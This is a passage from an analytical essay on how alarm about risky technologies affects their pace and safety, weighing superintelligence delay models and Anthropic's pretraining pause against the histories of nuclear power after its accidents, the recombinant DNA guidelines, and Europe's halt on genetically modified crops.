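He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that they might have 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and cures ageing. If the probability that it kills everyone at once is *x*, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

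Waiting can be better still if safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the chance of dying in a given year now, 2.5%, and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, about 0.07%. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
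|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of it. But people also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and those who die miss the long life they would have had in the 80% of cases where the launch succeeds. That loss is also about 2 points, so waiting is hardly worth it. Very fast safety progress favours short delays because the work is soon done, while very slow progress usually favours launching at once because waiting achieves so little.

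Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after a lab has a system capable of superintelligence but before the lab releases it widely, because researchers can finally test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

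In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent". The largest gap in Bostrom's analysis, as he points out himself, is that it ignores future generations. If extinction also means losing everyone who might have lived later, a much longer wait can be worthwhile, as Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper. His analysis also depends on how quickly extra time makes AI safer, which nobody knows. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should wait more than nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but not at all if it falls by 1%.

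### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

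The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delayed training (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can begin training in January with better methods than it had in November.

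Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Yet Lifland expects this rule to achieve more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more of AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These delay estimates are medians from a forecasting model with a wide range of possible results.

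However, days of delay are a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 years of one person's work, and a hundred is more than a quarter of the 373 full-time safety staff whom Olson counted at four labs in March. If they find a way to keep thieves from copying the model, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But executives who had worried about AI for years made the decision, so it is weak evidence of what fear among the general public would do.

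### Delay by one firm and delay by everyone

A lab that slows down alone can hold back the frontier only until a rival catches up. If it is three months ahead and pauses for two, the most advanced AI arrives up to two months later. If it pauses for six, the delay is still at most three months, and a competitor that may be less careful takes the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can likewise use its lead for safety, but no more than that. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

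Bostrom nevertheless finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and ends by itself when competitors catch up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. A government-ordered pause could last longer, but officials might exempt military projects or keep it in place after it stopped being useful.

If all American labs slowed down together, they could do so only for as long as their lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted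 on racing, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

There are detailed proposals for such an agreement. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using today's AI. Because the two governments do not trust each other, much of the proposal is about how each could verify that the other was complying.

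The two governments' agreements so far are much more modest. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

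None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still be useful because a government that sees a swarm of AI agents attacking its networks needs to know whether a rival sent them or lost control of them. Regular contact might also make each side less afraid of the other, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model lowers the risk even if neither side slows down.

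## Nuclear power after its accidents

People who think alarm does more harm than good often cite nuclear power. In their account, a few accidents frightened rich countries into building fewer reactors, which then burned more coal instead, and the smoke killed far more people than radiation did. If they are right, fear can increase total harm even while it makes each reactor safer. But reactors might have become safer anyway, and electricity companies had other reasons to stop building them.

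### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation, and people living nearby received a smaller dose on average than a chest X-ray gives.

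The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. Learning by use failed because the company that designed both reactors did not get a warning to Three Mile Island, although one of its engineers had urged it to warn its customers.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered refits at every plant. Owners had to install instruments that showed whether a valve was really open, redesign confusing control rooms and prepare emergency plans with local authorities. They also had to put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. Many operators had practised on a simulator of another plant's control room, but over the following decade nearly every plant got its own.

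The industry also began to inspect itself. Within nine months of the accident, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to examine and grade each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after the companies' belief that one more bad accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. INPO's leaders discussed the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where a poor grade was humiliating in front of rivals. INPO kept the grades from the public, so plant staff could admit mistakes without causing a scandal.

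Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the top executives left.

### How much safer the plants became

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Each shutdown means that something has gone wrong and tests the safety systems. Over the same period, American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output to about 90%, so safety improved without a loss of electricity.

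The reforms probably caused much of this improvement, but not all. New reactors have more unplanned shutdowns while their operators get used to them, so the average would have fallen anyway once companies stopped opening new plants. Owners also lose money whenever a reactor stops, so they would have tried to prevent shutdowns even if nobody had been afraid.

Engineers also estimate core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat badly enough to be damaged. The industry estimates that the American average fell by a factor of four or five between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, though some of that fall may come from better calculations rather than safer plants. One commonly cited figure for older American reactors is 1 in 20,000 a year. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in three accidents over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one meltdown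 per 4,000 reactor-years, but only one of the five reactors was American.

Neither measure would have revealed the damage workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection so the plant could keep running.

The broader evidence does not suggest that profit makes reactors more dangerous, although that case does. From the late 1990s, American electricity companies sold about half the country's reactors to independent firms, which sold power at market prices instead of prices set by regulators. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at the sold ones. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers'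 exposure to radiation, but meltdowns were too rare to measure.

Hausman's result supports Huang's view that commercial success and safety can go together. An independent owner could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars for every day its reactor stood idle, and a badly maintained reactor stands idle more often. But the NRC and INPO still oversaw the new owners, so the result does not show how the profit motive would affect safety without inspectors. The financial incentive is probably weaker for an AI lab, which can often keep selling a model after it misbehaves.

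### Patents, inspections and cancelled reactors

Inventors respond to alarm too. Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies*, counted 7,999 patents for nuclear reactors in 12 countries between 1974 and 2008. Applications fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005, a decline that began five years after Three Mile Island and two years before Chernobyl.

Berthélemy then estimated how patenting varied with construction, public research money and the actions of regulators. His coefficients imply the following differences in a country's patents:

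| Change in one year | Difference in patents |
|---|---|
| Two shutdowns for inspection per reactor instead of one | about +21% |
| One forced closure for every ten reactors instead of none | about −6% |
| Companies abandon one large half-built reactor instead of none | about −32% |
| Public research spending doubles | about +5% |

Inspections seem to encourage invention and losing customers seems to discourage it, much as invention first rises and then falls as liability increases. Berthélemy treats the reactor cancellations as largely a political consequence of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Companies in these countries abandoned 51 reactors during construction, 41 of them American.

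These estimates are fragile. The main result for inspections was positive in most of Berthélemy's checks, but it turned negative when he gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited. The effect of forced closures became too uncertain to distinguish from zero under a different statistical method. A slump in demand for electricity could have caused both the cancellations and the fall in patents. Most importantly, he did not separate patents for safer reactors from patents for cheaper ones, so his study cannot show how fear affected safety research.

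### Why reactors became so expensive

If fear stopped countries from building reactors, it probably did so partly by making them more expensive. Regulators wrote many new rules in the 1970s and 1980s, and some applied to half-built plants, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. But some of the rules came from experience. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned through important cables. Rothwell (1992), in *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, reports that licensing slowed after that fire and again after Three Mile Island.

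*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of costs. Across 107 American plants, the construction cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although builders normally expect later copies of a design to be cheaper than the first. Engineering, supervision and other indirect expenses accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987.

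Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the cost of one component, the airtight containment building around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to inspectors and quality checks that interfered directly with work on site, another 30% or so to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining productivity that no safety rule had directly required. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because tools or materials had not arrived.

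Suppose the containment building's cost rose from $100 million to $200 million. Without the direct interference, it would have cost $170 million, which is 15% less but still far more than before. This 15% may understate the effect of safety concerns, because the new design used much thicker steel as part of a cooling system that works without operators. The containment building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total costs in 1976 and 1987, and costs may have risen for different reasons in the rest of the plant. Productivity fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the reaction to Three Mile Island disrupted construction sites in ways that are hard to classify.

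Interest rates made every delay more expensive. In this invented example, a company borrows $3.0 billion in equal yearly instalments to build a reactor, and pays nothing back until it opens:

| | Interest at 5% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Six years to build | $3.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Twelve years to build | $4.2 billion | $6.8 billion |

American interest rates reached record levels around 1980, just as nuclear plants were taking longer to build. Together, the delays and high rates cost much more than either would have alone. Fear may have caused some of the delays, but not the high rates.

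Demand for electricity also grew much less than expected. In 1974 the US government expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 could have produced all the electricity it used that year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Companies cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about 30 years. Many of those cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

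Cheap natural gas later did more damage to the nuclear industry. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, 40 years after the accident, because it was losing money. Its owner now plans to reopen it because Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity to match the power its data centres use.

Costs and delays also depend on a country's institutions. People in Western countries and East Asia heard about the same accidents, but *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) finds that construction times have lengthened in the West and stayed fairly short and stable in East Asia. The paper argues that the power of local governments explains part of the difference.

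### The reactors nobody built after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned for days, spreading radioactive material over much of Europe. The reactor had serious design flaws, and its operators had been careless. Scientific American reports a projection of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, too few to detect among the cancers people would have had anyway. Thyroid cancer is the exception. It rose visibly in the worst-affected areas, though doctors can usually treat it.

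Many more people may have died because countries built fewer reactors afterwards. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life. They compared how fast 34 countries added reactors before and after the accident and found that growth fell by 0.301 reactors per country per year, or 389 reactors over 38 years (0.301 × 34 × 38). They used satellite data to measure how much cleaner the air became near new nuclear plants, and calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life.

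Every step of that calculation is open to question. Comparing growth before and after 1986 blames Chernobyl for the effects of other changes at about that time, including weaker demand and higher costs. The result also depends heavily on the method. When Makarin and colleagues adjusted for national income, the estimated fall in growth more than doubled, to 0.683 reactors a year.

The American part of the estimate is the weakest. American companies stopped ordering reactors in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, and reactors took about a decade to build. The number in operation was bound to level off once builders finished the earlier orders. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) nevertheless repeats the claim that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Makarin and colleagues still count 173 missing American reactors and 141 million lost years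 of life.

They also seem to confuse reactors with plants. The 389 are reactors, but the pollution estimate measures the effect of a plant turning on its first reactor, and many plants later open several. Multiplying the two figures therefore exaggerates the loss. Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and they could not subtract the harm from any meltdowns that the reactors that were never built might have caused.

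The evidence on politics is more persuasive, and suggests that coal's supporters used other people's fear to weaken a competitor. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms, though this estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress who received more of that money then became less likely to vote for nuclear power, a pattern that had not existed before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power, but no more speeches about hospitals or clean air.

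The slowdown may also have made nuclear power more dangerous. Democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them, so the average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to other countries. Older reactors have more incidents, and Makarin and colleagues cite estimates that the newest designs are at least 16 times less likely to suffer core damage. Although alarm after Three Mile Island made existing reactors safer, alarm also kept safer models out of use when it stopped new construction.

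### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan then shut all its other reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, argues that people then heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather. The paper could compare regions because prices rose most in those that had relied most on nuclear power.

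A study of 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population estimated that the nuclear shutdown caused roughly 1,280 extra deaths over four years. The accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths through the evacuation and is projected to cause about 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. The 21-city estimate is slightly lower than that, but if the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the shutdown caused about 4,600 deaths. That assumption is reasonable but uncertain, since climate and housing vary across Japan. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and some may have turned down the heating for that reason.

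Fear also contributed to the evacuation deaths. Many of the dead were elderly people whom the authorities had rushed out of hospitals and care homes. Some evacuation was necessary because nobody knew how much radiation would escape, but moving the frailest patients was probably more dangerous than letting them stay.

Germany's response provides the best evidence that abandoning nuclear power can lead to deaths. The government closed its oldest reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the loss of roughly the first half of the country's nuclear capacity. They trained a statistical model on hourly records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They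 estimated that the policy cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution.

In an earlier version from 2019, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year. That version estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The large revision shows that the total depends heavily on the method and on the value economists put on a life. The harm should shrink as Germany replaces its coal plants with wind and solar power.

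Their main conclusion is still hard to dispute. Suppose each of the ten or so closed reactors had a 1 in 4,000 chance of melting down every year, the worldwide historical rate. Together they would have had a meltdown about once in 400 years. If a meltdown cost €300 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing the reactors would have saved an average of €750 million a year, a quarter of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost.

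The German figures also cast doubt on the worldwide estimate for Chernobyl. emLab's *Out of phase* puts the lost capacity at about 12 gigawatts, or 12 large reactors. If each of the 1,100 deaths a year shortened a life by ten years, one such reactor would save about 37,000 years of life over 40 years. That is less than a twentieth of the 816,000 that Makarin and colleagues calculate for a plant. Older or less well filtered coal plants would do more harm than Germany's, and a plant with several reactors would save more lives, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

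Germany's choice was not the only possible response to fear of nuclear accidents. France relies far more on nuclear power, and after Fukushima its authorities tested how their plants would cope with extreme events and made limited changes to safety standards, according to I'MTech's *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a plan to give up nuclear power, while France's nuclear industry had close ties to its regulators.

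### Loosening the American rules

The United States is now trying to undo some of its caution. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months of receiving them. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In the order, he blamed the NRC for trying to protect people from remote risks without considering the downsides of doing so.

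It also told the NRC to reconsider how it judges the risk of radiation. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level. Under this assumption, if a dose of 100 units gives cancer to one person in 100, a dose of 1 unit gives it to one in 10,000. Most projections of deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima rely on this assumption, so tiny doses to millions of people add up to many cancers. It also supports a rule that plants must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when already below the legal limit. In January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped that rule for its own sites and programmes.

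Scientists cannot easily settle whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer, because any effect would be too small to detect. Those who would relax the assumption that they do should apply the same test to air pollution, because estimates of deaths from coal also depend on small increases in exposure across large populations. However, researchers have much more direct evidence of harm from dirty air at everyday levels.

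The new policy may not make nuclear power cheap. Evidence from containment buildings suggests that safety inspections and quality checks explain only a minority of the rise in costs, so builders would also have to manage their sites much better. Clearer and faster licensing could reduce interest costs without weakening any safety standard. Weakening inspections is riskier, because when INPO confronted managers like those at Peach Bottom, it needed the NRC's power to close plants. Another serious accident could also frighten the public into stopping construction again, which would cost the industry far more than the inspections did.

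### Coal's counterpart in AI

The argument against closing reactors works because people know what replaces them. Coal plants have killed people for generations, and researchers can estimate how many. Some uses of AI also replace something whose dangers can be measured. A city that bans robotaxis will have more human drivers, whose crash rates are well known, so a ban could cause more deaths, as Germany's closures did.

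When a lab delays a more capable model, its customers mostly keep using the existing one, which does no harm comparable to coal pollution. The delay could still lead to deaths if the new model would have helped scientists cure diseases sooner, but nobody can yet measure those losses as Jarvis and colleagues measured pollution. A less harmful substitute would also weaken the case for releasing the new model quickly, just as replacing reactors with wind power does less harm than replacing them with coal.

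The argument also depends on a limit to how bad an accident can be. Assuming one meltdown every 400 years, closing the German reactors would have been worthwhile only if a meltdown cost more than €1.2 trillion, several times as much as Fukushima. Suppose, similarly, that delaying an AI model by a year would lead to 100,000 deaths because cures arrived later, but would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The delay would save lives on average only if the catastrophe would kill more than 100 million people. No reactor accident could kill that many. Amodei thinks AI might, but Huang does not.

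## Biotechnology: research rules, crops, gene therapy and drug review

Unlike the radioactive material in a reactor, an escaped microbe can multiply. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who warned in the 1970s that accidents with engineered organisms would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious". Much like AI researchers today, biologists then feared a catastrophe that nobody had seen and had no way to estimate its likelihood.

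### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. An instructor on a summer course feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how easily bacteria could copy foreign genes.

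In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or join genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the suspected danger.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their plan into rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one where staff wore full-body protection. They also required researchers to use microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss had offered at Asilomar to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly die if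 it escaped. He succeeded after more than a year's work, so this alarm, like the CT scare, produced a new safety technology.

The danger soon looked much smaller. Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, as harmless. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes how the NIH relaxed its rules:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
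| June 1976 | First rules, binding only on research with NIH money |
| January 1979 | Lower containment for many experiments, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used |
| July 1981 | No NIH restrictions on most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Prior review only for certain experiments |

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, thought the rules had needed revision within six months. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* explains that they barely changed for two and a half years, partly because the first version had no procedure for changing them. The molecular biologists who wrote it had also consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic.

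Fredrickson complained of a "dangerous overreaction", but he believed scientists facing similar uncertainty should pause again. Those views are consistent because the original pause lasted seven months and did little harm, whereas the rules kept delaying research after the evidence had changed. The gain in safety was probably small, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

### Whether caution won the public's trust

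Admirers of Asilomar believe it also protected the field from a public backlash. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* credits the scientists with earning the public's trust and avoiding legislation. Berg later thought recombinant DNA might owe much of its success to this early caution, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

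But the public became alarmed. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. None became law, which Fredrickson attributes to intense lobbying by scientists. The NIH rules probably also contributed, because they gave legislators less reason to act. So Asilomar may have helped prevent a law, but it also gave the public reason to think the research was dangerous.

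Several historians doubt that the scientists' motives were as pure as the usual story implies. Cobb argues that they accepted rules because they expected the government to impose harsher ones. During the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which horrified Berg when he found out. Cobb thinks the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich if the public had known. Yi adds that the organisers kept human genetic engineering and weapons off the agenda. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but most people there cared more about how exciting the research would be.

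About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. The historian Luis Campos told them that people remember that meeting in three competing ways: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elite's attempt to escape oversight (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Hurlbut (2025) takes the last view further in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that letting scientists govern themselves won them freedom in the short run but eventually led to "reactive distrust". His claim is hard to test because distrust of genetic engineering has other causes, including the European food scares of the 1990s.

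### Rules and the first biotechnology companies

The alarm had a clearer effect on how companies worked than on how much people invested in them. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, shortly before the NIH rules appeared. They wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin, but cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which largely avoided the restrictions because it contained no unknown fragments of human or viral DNA.

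Genentech's rivals fared worse. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it and had to destroy the resulting clones. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team went to a biological warfare laboratory in Britain to find suitable facilities. Genentech won the race in 1978, and Yi argues that it might not have won without Asilomar. Investors do not seem to have minded the controversy. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price more than doubled within an hour.

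Some firms came to want regulation. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a company called the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. Somerville had no rules on recombinant DNA, and after 200 worried residents came to a meeting, its officials refused a permit and considered a complete ban. The company tried Boston, met more protests, and then settled in Cambridge, which had some of the strictest rules in the country.

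Biogen, another early company, chose Cambridge in 1980 because, as one of its executives said, "the battle […] has been fought" there. It helped the city restore its rules, which a later ordinance had accidentally repealed. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to annual permit reviews, because they would let the city shut an expensive building at any time. Banks and landlords later asked companies for proof of local approval before lending or leasing to them. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had passed rules of their own.

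This is good evidence that companies can prefer strict, settled rules to no rules, but it does not show that strict rules attract more investment than lenient ones. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. In California, companies looked for permissive towns, and *The New York Times* credited looser rules with the industry's faster early growth there. The lesson applies best to investments that a company can't move. For example, an AI company planning a data centre might welcome limits on noise and water use if they protected the project from a ballot measure halfway through construction.

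### Europe's halt on modified crops

Genetically modified crops reached Europe just after the mad cow disease crisis had made people distrust official assurances about food. Several governments blocked new approvals, and the European Union authorised no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

The effect on research was severe. Applications for field trials fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2002. In a survey for the European Commission, 61% of private companies said they had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years. American companies were still running about a thousand trials a year, so a general loss of interest in the technology cannot explain the decline. Some of the investment moved abroad. The German company BASF, for example, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012.

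The gain in safety is much harder to find. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found no sign that food from modified crops was riskier than other food. Alarm did change one aspect of how the crops were designed. Engineers had often added antibiotic-resistance genes to identify which plants had taken up new DNA, and in 2001 the EU told regulators to phase out any of these genes that might endanger health or the environment. Breeders had other ways to identify the plants, so this precaution was far less of a burden than the halt.

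Europe has since moved towards looser rules. Gene editing makes small, targeted changes to an organism's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that plants altered this way fell under the same law as older genetically modified crops. But in December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt edited plants from most of that law if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides would not qualify.

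### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

The most serious accusation against opponents of genetically modified crops concerns Golden Rice, which was modified to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In a 2014 study, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India since 2002. They also calculated that the Indian government must have believed the rice would impose costs of about $199 million a year to justify the delay.

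The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes Golden Rice was ready at the start of the century. The first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, while the best second-generation plants, which appeared in 2005, had up to 37, according to *From disagreements to dialogue*. Breeders still had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow, and in 2014 the institute leading the work reported disappointing yields. If the rice could not have reached farmers before 2009, the loss falls from a decade's worth to about three years' worth, or roughly 430,000 years of life.

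Some objections to the rice itself are out of date. *Genetically Modified Plants* reports the critics' calculation that an adult would have to eat nearly 2.3 kg a day, dry weight, to get enough vitamin A. That matches the weak first version. The table adjusts the figure for other versions, assuming that the vitamin A people get rises in proportion to the carotenoids:

| Version | Carotenoids per gram | Dry rice an adult would need each day |
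|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1.6 micrograms | 2.3 kg |
| Version approved in the Philippines | about 3.5 to 11 micrograms | 0.3 to 1.0 kg |
| Best second-generation plants | 37 micrograms | 0.1 kg |

On these figures, the approved rice could supply a useful part of the vitamin A people need, but often not all of it. Vitamin A capsules can also prevent deficiency, so the harm from delaying the rice depends on how many children don't get them.

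Fear may still have caused some of the technical delay. Activists destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and every extra test took time and money from a project that had no profits to fund it. The Philippines approved the rice for growing and eating in 2021, but a court halted it in 2024 after farmers and scientists who opposed it filed a petition, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*. Even before that ruling, *Enabling food system innovation* noted that nobody knew how many people would plant, buy and eat it.

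China's delay of Bt rice is a clearer example because the crop was ready. Bt rice makes its own insecticide, so it needs less spraying. Chinese regulators certified it as safe in 2009, but the government did not let farmers grow it. Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019), in *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China*, estimated that this cost the country $12 billion a year over the following decade, including damage from pesticides. The delay prolonged the harm from pesticides, much as holding back nuclear power prolonged the harm from coal.

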